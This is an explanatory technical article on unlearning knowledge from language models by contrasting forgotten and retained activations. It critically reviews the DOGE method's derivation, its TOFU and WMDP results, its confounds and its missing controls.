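# Finding directions for knowledge removal by contrasting forgotten and retained data

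## What unlearning asks for, and what a direction is

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that tries to remove something a trained model has learned without retraining it from scratch. It grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand the erasure of their personal data, but a neural network trained on a record may still reproduce it after the record's holder has deleted it. Large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous text collections, have added other things to remove, such as copyrighted books, toxic language, and practical knowledge about weapons.

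One family of unlearning methods uses a network's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes for every piece of text. Researchers compare the representations of the material they want to remove with those of the material they want to keep, derive one or more directions from the difference, and edit the network along or away from them. This could remove knowledge more precisely than ordinary further training. Such a direction may isolate the targeted knowledge, but it may also capture mostly what the two bodies of text share, or the fact that one consists of research papers and the other of encyclopaedia articles.

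### The problem and its ideal

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, which is everything else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the goal as a model that behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Retraining on that set is perfect by definition, but it usually costs too much for a large model, which is why other methods exist.

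A model retrained without the forget set still answers questions about it with fluent guesses, some of them correct. By this definition, an edited model that answers the same questions with gibberish has missed the target, even though it no longer outputs the removed information.

The definition is hard to apply to hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks from finished language models. Nobody can list every training document that contributed to such knowledge, and they had no retrained copy to compare with. Their forget set is a sample of biology papers from the PubMed database and documents from the code site GitHub, and the unlearning has to generalise from this sample to the whole topic. Their retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also collected retain sets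 on the same subjects as the forget set, but their method worked better when the retain set was clearly different in content, so that training on it did not teach the removed knowledge back.

A convenient retain set has a drawback when a method builds its direction from the difference between the forget and retain sets. Virology papers differ from Wikipedia articles in vocabulary and genre as well as in danger, and the difference includes all three. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) instead matched each retain set as closely as they could to its forget set. Where they wanted to remove a tendency, such as flattery, every forget example has a harmless counterpart with the same prompt or surrounding context. What a contrast can isolate therefore depends on the choice of retain set.

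### Activations, spread and projection

Nearly all the language models concerned are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, as it changes from layer to layer, as a residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by a linear map and writes to it by adding its own output, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream until another layer adds its negative. For example, in a stream with two coordinates, a token might start as (1, 0). If one layer adds (0, 2) and the next adds (1, −1), the stream becomes (2, 1). A later layer that reads with the weights (0, 1) gets the second coordinate, 1. Real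 streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of coordinates.

The stream's individual coordinates are not special, because if the stream and every matrix that touches it are rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect a topic to sit in coordinate 512, and the methods look for directions at any angle to the coordinate axes. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is its activation, whether in the stream or inside the layer.

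Projection splits an activation into a part along a direction and a part perpendicular to it. If x = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, then uᵀx = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The projection of x on u is therefore 2u = (1.2, 1.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6). Projecting out u means keeping only the remainder, which is (I − uuᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix. Projecting out a subspace gives (I − QQᵀ)x, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

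The covariance matrix describes how activations spread. Suppose the forget set gives four activations, (3, 2), (3, −2), (−3, 2) and (−3, −2), and the retain set gives (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Averaging the products of the coordinates gives a forget covariance with 9 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a retain covariance with 9 and 1 on the diagonal. The forget activations spread most along the first axis, but the retain activations spread just as much along it, so it doesn't help tell the sets apart. The sets differ only along the second axis. Much of the dispute about these methods involves the same issue, that the direction in which the forget data spread most may not be the one that distinguishes them from the retain data.

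Subtracting the mean first can change the leading direction. The activations (5, 1) and (5, −1) have average squares of 25 and 1 along the two axes, so their leading direction is the first axis, which is the direction of their mean. After the mean is subtracted, the average squares are 0 and 1, and the leading direction is the second axis. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the mean in. The toxicity edit in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) removes the mean direction before selecting a subspace, because that direction carries general information about syntax and meaning that the edit should not change.

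In practice, singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the leading directions. It factors a matrix R, whose columns are the activations, as R = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are directions at right angles, and the singular values in Σ measure the strength of the data along each. For the four forget activations above, the singular values are 6 and 4, and their squares divided by the number of activations equal the 9 and 4 in the covariance matrix. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, keep the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values reach a chosen share of the total. The first direction here holds 36/52, or 69%, so a threshold of 95% would keep both. If the second coordinates were ±0.5 instead of ±2, the first direction alone would hold 97%. If all retained activations lay exactly on the first axis, the second would be the null space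 of the retain set, and an edit restricted to it on the layer's input side would not change the layer's outputs for retained data. Real data rarely leave a direction completely empty, so "null space" in this literature generally means the directions with singular values below some threshold.

### Three things called a direction

The word covers three different objects, and papers move between them without notice.

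An activation direction is a unit vector u in the space of activations at one layer. It may be a leading direction from an SVD, or the difference between the average activations on forgotten and retained data, as in the DOGE method. It may also be the weight vector of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Each direction is specific to its layer. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), probes for toxicity at different depths of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another (1 means parallel, 0 means at right angles), so that model has no single toxicity direction. Probes at neighbouring layers were somewhat more similar.

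The second object is a low-rank change to a weight matrix. The simplest has rank one and the form ΔW = baᵀ, which adds b(aᵀx) to the layer's output for an input x. Even this change contains two directions. The input direction a determines which inputs the change affects, and the output direction b determines what gets added for them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) writes the new matrix as W + BA, where B has only a few columns and A equally few rows, so BA is a sum of a few rank-one changes. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) builds a single rank-one change from averages, using the mean activation on toxic text as the input direction and the difference between the toxic and non-toxic means as the output direction.

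The last kind of direction is the displacement, the difference between all the weights after unlearning and all the weights before, which is a vector with billions of dimensions. Its length is a poor guide to its effect. For example, if a model outputs a weighted sum of two inputs and its weights move from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9), the displacement is (0.1, −0.1). The output does not change on the input (1, 1), but it changes by 10 on (50, −50). *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports something similar in full-size models. The weight vectors of the 2,000 neurons most aligned with toxicity kept a cosine similarity close to one with their original values, but the paper's method shifted those neurons' activations markedly more than two rival methods with equally small weight changes.

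### From activations to weights and back

Suppose a layer computes h = Wx and we want to remove the component of its output along a unit vector u. Projecting it out gives (I − uuᵀ)Wx, which is the same as replacing W with (I − uuᵀ)W. For example, if W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and u = (0, 1), the new matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), so the second coordinate of the output is zero for every input. Removing an activation direction this way changes the weights by −u(uᵀW), a rank-one matrix with u on its output side.

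Multiplying on the other side removes u from the layer's input instead. W(I − uuᵀ) has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), so the part of the input along u no longer affects the output, but the output can still have a component along u. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, edit image classifiers this way, using W(I − αQQᵀ), where α runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (full removal). For each class to be forgotten, they take the average activation, subtract the part that a combination of the retained classes' averages can reproduce, and build Q from the remainder. *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025) has a similar derivation for video generators, which turns a correction to an activation into a change in the next layer's weights.

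The stream is a sum, though, so the token vectors and all other layers can still write along u after it is removed from one layer's output. Removing u entirely requires editing every matrix that writes to the stream, as well as the constant terms (biases) added alongside their outputs. An edit to a layer's input side is narrower still, because it affects only that layer.

Ordinary training makes edits of the same kind without anyone choosing a direction. Saha, Garg and Roy show that for a linear layer with the squared-error loss ½‖Wx − y‖², the gradient is (Wx − y)xᵀ, the output error times the input. Other losses change the error term, but it is still multiplied by the input. Sondej and colleagues write the update over many tokens as ΔW = Σ gₜaₜᵀ, where aₜ is the activation entering the layer at token t and gₜ is the gradient at its output. This update changes the layer's output for a new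 input x by Σ gₜ(aₜᵀx). For example, if the update contains only the pair a = (1, 0) and g = (0, 2), the output for (3, 5) changes by (0, 6), while the output for (0, 5) stays the same.

The activations in the forget set determine which inputs an unlearning step affects, and the damage to retained inputs is proportional to their overlap with those activations. Saha and colleagues used this relationship in continual learning, where a network must learn new tasks without losing old ones. They remove from each new gradient the part that lies in the leading input directions of the old tasks, so that old outputs barely change. For unlearning, Xiao and colleagues state the goal as ΔWx ≈ 0 for every retained input x and a large ΔWx for the forgotten ones.

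The rule applies to one layer at a time, and editing an early layer changes the inputs of every later one. It is exact only for plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales the step of each weight separately, which moves the update out of the span of the inputs. Subject to these limits, the rule connects the three objects. Each training step adds pairs of directions to each matrix, and the displacement is the sum of all the steps over all the layers.

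### Baselines and measures

Some methods recur as baselines. Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set, raising the prediction error there without limit, and soon wrecks the model. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set to limit this damage. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, replaces the unlimited loss with one that has a lower bound. Its gradient for an answer fades once the model's probability for that answer has fallen far below the original value. In their theoretical analysis, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

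Researchers usually compare unlearning methods on TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language models. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built it by having GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. One trains a model on all of them and then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors exist nowhere else, one can produce the ideal result by training a second model on only the retained authors.

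ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before it was trained on the benchmark's authors and 0.98 afterwards, so a model that doesn't know the answers can still score above zero. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) uses this point to criticize several competing methods, which scored far below the retrained model on the forget set because most of their answers were nonsense.

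Answer probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer's tokens. Using the mean keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The truth ratio uses the same length-adjusted probability. It is the average for five false answers divided by the value for a paraphrase of the true answer. If the false answers average 0.1 and the paraphrase gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, and the model still clearly gives the true answer a higher probability. A drop in answer probability could hide this, because a model may assign less probability to the exact wording while still ranking the true answer first.

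Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model on the forget set with those of the retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two distributions and returns a p-value; a high p-value means that the test found no clear difference between the models. Forgetting too much lowers the p-value, as does forgetting too little. The p-value also depends on the number of questions, so comparing it across settings can be misleading. In the results of Xiao and colleagues, a Phi-1.5 model that had undergone no unlearning scored −2.5 on a logarithmic scale with 1% of the authors in the forget set and −16.9 with 10%. The test used 40 questions in the first case and 400 in the second, which probably explains most of the difference.

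Maini and colleagues measure model utility alongside forget quality. They compute ROUGE, probability and truth ratio on each of three sets of questions (retained authors, real authors and facts about the world), then take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so a single value near zero pulls the whole score down.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues, is simpler. It has four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores 25%. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B, an open model, scored 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cybersecurity. General ability is measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, on which the same model scored 58.5%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs WMDP with MMLU and again uses Wikitext as the retain set. WMDP's weakness is that a broken model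 also scores 25%.

### Four questions for every case

Unlearning should remove the knowledge even when someone asks for it in other words. Maini and colleagues worry that an algorithm may change the outputs only around a particular query. Their truth ratio cannot rule this out, because it rephrases the answer but not the question. In image classifiers, Hatami and colleagues found that several existing methods greatly lowered the final layer's bias for the forgotten class, so the classifier stopped naming that class while its deeper layers still distinguished it from the others. Probing the activations or rewording the questions can detect knowledge that remains.

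Unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close to the target, and averages over many subjects hide this damage. When Maini and colleagues removed 5% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B by gradient difference, ROUGE dropped sharply on the retained invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. Li and colleagues kept the MMLU average of their edited model nearly intact, but its scores in virology and computer security fell steeply. Methods should also be compared at equal levels of damage. Sondej and colleagues stop every method once the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text have moved a fixed small distance from the original model's, and Xiao and colleagues compare only versions that keep 95% of the original utility.

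If a random direction of the same size works as well as one found by contrasting the two sets, the contrast has contributed nothing. Li and colleagues state that vectors derived from a topic are more precise than a generic direction, but only a run with a generic direction can show this. A random unit vector captures on average 1/d of the squared length of an activation with d coordinates, which is half when d is 2 but only 1/4,096 when d is 4,096. Projecting it out will usually do nothing, so beating it is weak evidence for a method. The evidence is weaker still in trained models, because they use only part of their width. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) puts the effective dimension of one residual stream at roughly 170 to 195 through the middle layers, after setting aside a few coordinates of extreme variance. (Effective dimension here is the squared sum of the variances divided by the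 sum of their squares; variances of 9 and 4 give 1.7 dimensions out of two.) A fairer control would be a random direction from inside the part that the model uses, removing as much activation as the method does. A random vector is much harder to beat when a method pushes activations towards a vector instead of projecting one out.

A relearning test checks whether the removal lasts. Sondej and colleagues train the unlearned model for ten epochs (full passes) on hazardous material related to the forget set, test it on questions that this training did not contain, and report the result from the point in training when the most knowledge has returned. In their experiments, much of what standard methods had removed came back. Knowledge that returns on questions outside the new training was probably still in the weights, though related facts can also help a model infer an answer. Putting a retrained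 model through the same ten epochs would distinguish these explanations, and TOFU can supply such a model. Sondej and colleagues nevertheless avoid TOFU, arguing that removal may look more durable than it is when fine-tuning has only just inserted the knowledge.

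## DOGE, a direction from the difference of two averages

The easiest way to find a direction from a forget set and a retain set is to average the activations on each and subtract one average from the other. DOGE, short for "direction guided unlearning", is an unlearning method built on this subtraction. Wen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Lock on Target! Precision Unlearning via Directional Control*, propose it as a remedy for two kinds of damage. Collateral forgetting is the loss of neighbouring facts, as when a model that loses an author's address can no longer name her books. Generality forgetting is their term for the loss of abilities unrelated to the target. They blame both on imprecise weight updates, and they say their direction identifies the exact subspace associated with the unwanted knowledge, which is a strong claim for a method that uses one vector per layer.

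### From two averages to a training loss

To set its direction, DOGE keeps only the K forget examples furthest from the centroid of the retained examples, with K = 12. Wen and colleagues compute these distances from vectors produced by a sentence encoder, which they do not name. On TOFU they remove ten of the 200 invented authors, so the forget set holds 200 questions, and 12 of these set the direction for the rest. They reason that the target knowledge often looks much like its nearest neighbours in the retain set, and that the most distant examples give a clearer contrast.

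The language model then reads the 12 chosen questions and the whole retain set. At each layer, Wen and colleagues record the residual stream at the last token, the only position that can draw on the entire input. They subtract the averages and scale the result to length one:

U = (average of x over the 12 forget questions) − (average of x over the retain set)

u = U / ‖U‖

During training, u alters the stream. For a forget question, the activation x becomes (I + uuᵀ)x, which doubles its component along u. For a retained question, x becomes (I − uuᵀ)x, which deletes that component. The forget loss, L_forget, is the cross-entropy on the forgotten answers with the component doubled. (Cross-entropy is the usual training loss of a language model, and it is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.) The retain loss mixes runs with and without the deletion:

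L_retain = (1 − p_r) · L(unaltered stream) + p_r · L(stream without u)

In the main runs, p_r is 0.5. Training minimises L_retain − L_forget, so the weight updates push the model to make retained answers more likely and forgotten answers less likely. The alterations are applied only during training, and the finished model is an ordinary network with different weights.

Wen and colleagues misleadingly describe u as a direction in the model's parameter space. It is a direction in activation space, with 4,096 coordinates in the model they use, which has eight billion weights. The method never adds u to the weights; it uses u only to shape the gradients that change them. They also describe the loss backwards, writing that training maximises L_retain and minimises L_forget. With cross-entropy, that would teach the model the answers it should forget and erase those it should retain. The formula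 has the correct signs, and their results make sense only if the code follows it.

Suppose two forget questions give the activations (1, 3) and (7, 7), with average (4, 5), and two retained questions give (2, 1) and (0, 1), with average (1, 1). Dividing the difference between the averages, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 3) has a component of 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 along u, so doubling that component changes the activation to (1, 3) + 3u = (2.8, 5.4). Deleting the component along u from the retained activation (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), as in the earlier projection example.

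Suppose a layer with a single output w·x takes this stream as its input, and the output error and step size are both 1. A step of gradient ascent on the forget question adds that question's activation to w, and a step of descent on the retained question subtracts that question's activation. Each step changes the output on a later, unaltered input by the dot product of the change in w and that input's activation.

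| | Change on the forget question (1, 3) | Change on the retained question (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forget step | +10 | +5 |
| Ordinary retain step | −5 | −5 |
| Total without u | +5 | 0 |
| Forget step with u doubled | +19 | +11 |
| Retain step with u deleted | +1 | −1 |
| Total with u | +20 | +10 |

With u, the change on the forget question is four times as large, partly because the retain step no longer undoes the forget step. But the retained question, which ordinary training left unchanged, now changes by 10 because its activation also has a component along u. The forget step would have the same effect on a retained activation at right angles to u, such as (4, −3), with or without the doubling. A difference of averages guarantees that forget activations lie further along u on average, here 6.4 against 1.4, but not that the retained component is zero.

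With only two coordinates, the example exaggerates the overlap, and in a real model the errors differ from question to question. The example also leaves out how layers interact. The formulas apply the doubling at every layer and the stream carries each addition forward, so a component that kept the same direction through ten layers would grow about a thousandfold unless the layers in between cancelled it. Wen and colleagues do not discuss this. A theorem in linear concept erasure supports difference-of-averages directions, but it concerns edits that make two groups' averages equal, while these training edits push the averages further apart.

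### The TOFU results

Wen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors and then ran five epochs of unlearning on 5% of them. They compared DOGE with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RMU, from Li and colleagues, pushes the activations of forget data towards a random vector. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer. All scores are percentages.

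| | Forget ROUGE | Retain ROUGE | Forget probability | Retain probability | World-facts ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 39.2 | 98.9 | 10.8 | 99.2 | 89.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 58.5 | 73.7 | 40.2 | 68.2 | 19.9 |
| Gradient difference | 56.3 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 20.3 |
| RMU | 44.9 | 77.8 | 43.8 | 91.0 | 21.7 |
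| DPO | 60.6 | 56.0 | 37.1 | 93.0 | 21.9 |
| NPO | 64.3 | 86.0 | 49.9 | 64.5 | 22.0 |
| DOGE | 50.5 | 52.9 | 30.4 | 69.2 | 19.8 |

DOGE lowers the probability of the forgotten answers more than any other method. Wen and colleagues also claim that it has the lowest forget ROUGE, but RMU's is more than five points lower.

DOGE damages knowledge the model should have kept. Precision here is the gap between a model's ROUGE scores on retained and forgotten authors. That gap is 2.4 points for DOGE, against 59.7 for the retrained model, 32.9 for RMU and 21.7 for NPO. Only DPO does worse, with a retain score below its forget score. The retrained model scores 39.2 on authors it has never seen, so fluent guessing scores roughly 40. The DOGE model scores 52.9 on retained authors, so its answers about them are closer to guesses than to the answers it gave before unlearning.

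DOGE does better on probability, where its gap is 38.8 points, more than for gradient ascent (28.0) or NPO (14.6) but less than for RMU (47.2) or DPO (55.9). The two measures can differ because probability scores the model on the correct answer one token at a time, while ROUGE scores what the model writes unaided, where one early mistake can make the rest wrong. Wen and colleagues credit DOGE with the best retain probability only in comparison with the two gradient methods, and its lead over gradient ascent is one point.

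They do not report model utility, but their table has the nine scores used to calculate it. The harmonic mean of those scores is 0.63 before unlearning, 0.39 after DOGE, and between 0.40 and 0.41 after the five other methods. The 95% rule of Xiao and colleagues would require about 0.60 and so exclude every method in the comparison.

Much of the lost utility comes from questions about world facts, such as the capital of Australia. World-facts ROUGE falls from 89.6 to between 19.8 and 22.0 for all six methods, which is peculiar because the methods work quite differently and other groups do not see such a collapse. *UCD* (2025) removed 10% of the authors from the larger Llama-2-13B, and world-facts ROUGE was still 92.9 after NPO and 86.3 after gradient difference. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison,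 since it ran NPO on Llama-3.1-8B with the same 5% of authors. Utility after NPO was 0.61 there, while the NPO row of Wen and colleagues works out at 0.41.

So something in the shared setup probably hurt every method, perhaps the amount of training or the way the evaluation scored short answers. The published settings don't identify the cause. The main text gives a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for TOFU, but the appendix gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DOGE and gradient difference and 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the other four. The appendix also defines RMU by a formula with no target vector, which raises some doubt about how faithfully the paper implemented that baseline. Baseline results also vary between papers. In the runs of Turani and colleagues, gradient ascent drove utility to zero on this split at every model size, but here it does about as well as the other methods. The table is a fair comparison only if the setup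 hurt all six methods equally.

The forget quality results also weaken the claims. Wen and colleagues say that DOGE has the best value, but DOGE scores 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ and DPO scores 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is better. Both are more than 50,000 times smaller than 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a model indistinguishable from the retrained one, so ranking them means little. One of the truth ratios behind this kind of test also looks wrong. The retrained model's truth ratio on the forget set is listed as 39.2, below the 47.9 before unlearning. It should be higher, because a model that was never trained on the forget set should give the false answers relatively more probability. The number is identical to the same model's ROUGE score, so it may be a copying error.

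### What the direction contributes

The cleanest test of the direction is to compare DOGE with gradient difference, a comparison that Wen and colleagues do not make. Without its changes to the stream, DOGE has the same loss as gradient difference, and the appendix lists the same learning rate for both methods. Gradient difference can therefore serve as a version of DOGE without a direction, alongside the three ablations in which Wen and colleagues removed one component at a time.

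| | Forget probability | Retain probability | Forget ROUGE | Retain ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direction (gradient difference) | 50.9 | 67.9 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Doubling on forget data only | 51.5 | 68.3 | 60.1 | 51.5 |
| Deletion on retained data only | 40.8 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| Both, without selecting 12 examples | 45.0 | 75.5 | 58.0 | 45.3 |
| Both, with selection (DOGE) | 30.4 | 69.2 | 50.5 | 52.9 |

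Compared with using no direction, the full method lowers forget probability by 20.5 points and retain ROUGE by 19.4. Doubling alone produces no extra forgetting and lowers retain ROUGE by almost 21 points. Deletion alone lowers the probability of forgotten and retained answers by similar amounts.

Adding the doubling to the deletion improves all four numbers, with forget probability falling by 10 points and retain probability rising by 14. General damage cannot explain this result, and we would not have expected it from the two-coordinate example. It is the best evidence in the paper that u carries some information about the forget set. The selection step also helps on most measures, though retain probability is highest without it. Wen and colleagues do not specify what replaced the 12 examples in the run without selection, but it was presumably the whole forget set.

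The deletion mainly affects forgetting, although the DOGE paper describes it as a protection for retained knowledge. Without it, forget probability rises from 30.4 to 51.5, while retain probability changes by less than a point and retain ROUGE by 1.4. In the worked example, the deletion likewise helped forgetting by keeping the retain step from reversing the forget step.

The sweep of p_r, the share of the retain loss that uses the deletion, is hard to reconcile with this. As p_r rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the probability of both forgotten and retained answers rose steadily, the truth ratio fell, and ROUGE fell and then rose. Yet dropping the deletion amounts to setting p_r to zero, and that run had a forget probability of 51.5. For both results to hold, forget probability would have to fall sharply between 0 and 0.2 and then rise again. That may be what happened, but differences between runs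 could also explain it, and Wen and colleagues give one number per setting, with no repeated seeds or error bars. They also say that DOGE still forgets best at the highest p_r, by both ROUGE and probability, but RMU's ROUGE is already better than DOGE's when p_r is 0.5.

### Hazardous knowledge, leakage and cost

DOGE looks better on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. One epoch of training lowered accuracy from 46.0% to 24.9%, which is chance level, while MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.6%.

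| | MMLU accuracy | WMDP-cyber accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.8 | 46.0 |
| NPO | 63.2 | 29.7 |
| DOGE | 61.6 | 24.9 |
| RMU | 61.3 | 25.2 |
| Gradient difference | 60.2 | 25.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 58.8 | 24.6 |

The model still scores 61.6 on MMLU, so it is not broken. The direction gains 1.4 points of MMLU over gradient difference, at about the same accuracy on hazardous questions. Its advantage over RMU is 0.3 points on each test, but the cyber part has roughly 2,000 questions, so sampling error alone is about one point there and the two methods are effectively tied. Wen and colleagues do not break MMLU down by subject, so the results would not show damage to computer security, the subject nearest the target. They also do not name the retain set for this experiment. If it was the usual Wikipedia text, u also contains the difference in genre.

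Wen and colleagues report a score called PrivLeak as a measure of robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answers it would otherwise withhold). The score is based on a membership inference attack, which uses the model's losses to guess whether a text was in the forget set. DOGE scores −84.26, about the same as gradient ascent (−84.21) and gradient difference (−84.50). The remaining methods score between −85 and −100, so no method comes near the ideal score of zero. PrivLeak doesn't change the prompts, as a jailbreak test would have to. Turani and colleagues did this for their own method by wrapping every forget question in seven kinds of adversarial framing, such as a claim of administrator authority. Wen and colleagues also didn't run a relearning test, so their results don't show whether the knowledge has gone from the weights.

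DOGE takes little compute. On two A800 processors, DOGE unlearning took 512 seconds, including 126 to find the direction. Gradient ascent took 386 seconds, gradient difference 489, RMU 564, NPO 658 and DPO 706.

### What else separates the two averages

Subtracting averages isolates a concept only if the two sets differ in nothing else, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) states explicitly. Forget and retain sets rarely meet this condition, so u also includes any other average differences between them.

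*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. The paper studied steering, which adds a vector to the stream to make a model express a concept. It also computed its vectors from averages, subtracting the mean of all the concept means from the mean for the target concept. The experiment used ten concepts and two datasets of equal size. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic cluster. In the skewed data, the steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it was mostly a topic vector, and its score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Projecting out the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, which means the vector still contained the concept.

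Other confounds work the same way. If a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and nearly all its mistakes fall on one of the two labels, a vector from correct to incorrect cases will largely point from one label to the other, as *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains. Using a principal component instead of the subtraction did not fix the problem in that paper, because the data caused it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) examined what a mean-difference vector for biomedical questions made a model write about, and found a broad mixture of unrelated topics.

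TOFU largely avoids this problem because GPT-4 wrote the questions about both forgotten and retained authors, so genre and style are nearly constant. The two sets still differ in names, countries, literary genres, and the phrasing and length of the questions. Turani and colleagues found direct evidence that phrasing affects the directions. They computed forget directions on TOFU twice, from the original text and from a paraphrase with the same facts. The directions from the paraphrase still suppressed the memorised answers, but less strongly. If the directions contained only the facts, the change in wording should have made no difference.

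Choosing only 12 examples also makes the average noisier. If single activations typically lie a distance σ from the true average, the average of 200 of them is off by about σ/√200, or 0.07σ, and the average of 12 by about σ/√12, or 0.29σ. If the true difference between forget and retain averages were 0.3σ, nearly half of the squared length of U would be noise. These estimates assume a random draw, but DOGE deliberately picks outliers, so one or two authors with unusual names, or a handful of long questions, could supply most of the 12. Nobody has measured how much this matters for DOGE, but the better results with selection suggest that the stronger contrast can be worth the noise.

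The encoder also influences which examples count as outliers. Turani and colleagues used a sentence encoder to recognise questions about forgotten TOFU authors. The results hardly changed when they replaced it with BM25, a search formula that only matches words. If Wen and colleagues' encoder behaves similarly, the 12 furthest questions are the ones with the most unusual vocabulary. They are also, by construction, the forget questions least like anything in the retain set, but collateral forgetting is worst where the two sets are close.

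Wen and colleagues acknowledge part of this, listing as a limitation that the method depends on a clear distinction between forget and retain samples, which may not be readily available. (Their other limitation is the resources needed to extract the direction, which could burden small research teams.) The distinction is blurred in their main benchmark, TOFU. When Turani and colleagues measured how similar each TOFU question was to the nearest cluster of forget questions, the highest scores in the retain set overlapped with scores in the forget set.

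### The missing control

None of the ablations replaces u with a different vector, so they cannot show that the contrast between forget and retain data matters. This is worth testing because, in a related method, a random vector worked slightly better than one taken from a probe for truthful statements. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models so that the activations of hazardous text either moved towards a fixed vector or lost their component along it. Moving Zephyr-7B's activations towards the random vector lowered its WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6%, while moving them towards the probe's vector lowered it to 28.2%.

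Removing a component is closer to what DOGE does. In one of their experiments, projecting out a random vector left accuracy at 50.2%, and in another it lowered accuracy to 37.7%. Projecting out the truthfulness vector lowered accuracy to 32.9% and MMLU from 58.4% to 52.0%, though truthfulness has no particular connection with pathogens or malware. Removing a direction that the model uses heavily can thus reduce hazardous knowledge even if the direction is unrelated to it, but this also considerably damages the model's general abilities.

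For DOGE, a random u would be a poor control, because activations have almost no component along it and the method would become close to gradient difference. A better control would be the average activation of the 12 retained questions furthest from the retain centroid, minus the average of the other retained questions. This direction would also come from the model's activations and have the same bias towards outliers, but it would have no link to the forgotten authors. If training with it lowered forget probability to around 30, the contrast between the forget and retain sets would have contributed nothing.

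### Later tests of the same kind of direction

No independent replication of DOGE seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest work is by Turani and colleagues, who also derive directions from forget and retain averages on TOFU but don't change the model's weights. They group the forget set into clusters and store an average activation for each. When a question resembles a cluster closely enough, their system rotates the model's activations away from that cluster's direction. It leaves the activations unchanged for all other questions.

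The DOGE paper compares two ways of building the direction. One subtracts the whole retain average from the forget average, and the other removes only the forget average's component along the retain average. Forgetting and utility were nearly identical, but at high strength the plain difference damaged fluency sooner on the models with one and three billion weights. The paper attributes this to the plain difference keeping components that both sets share and that fluent writing needs.

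The near tie may occur because the two constructions give similar directions. If the retain average is (10, 0) and the forget average is (9.9, 1), the plain difference is (−0.1, 1) and the other construction gives (0, 1), which is almost parallel. Averages over similar texts tend to have similar lengths, so the choice may not matter much on TOFU. It can matter elsewhere, since the averages (4, 5) and (1, 1) from the worked example give two directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.14.

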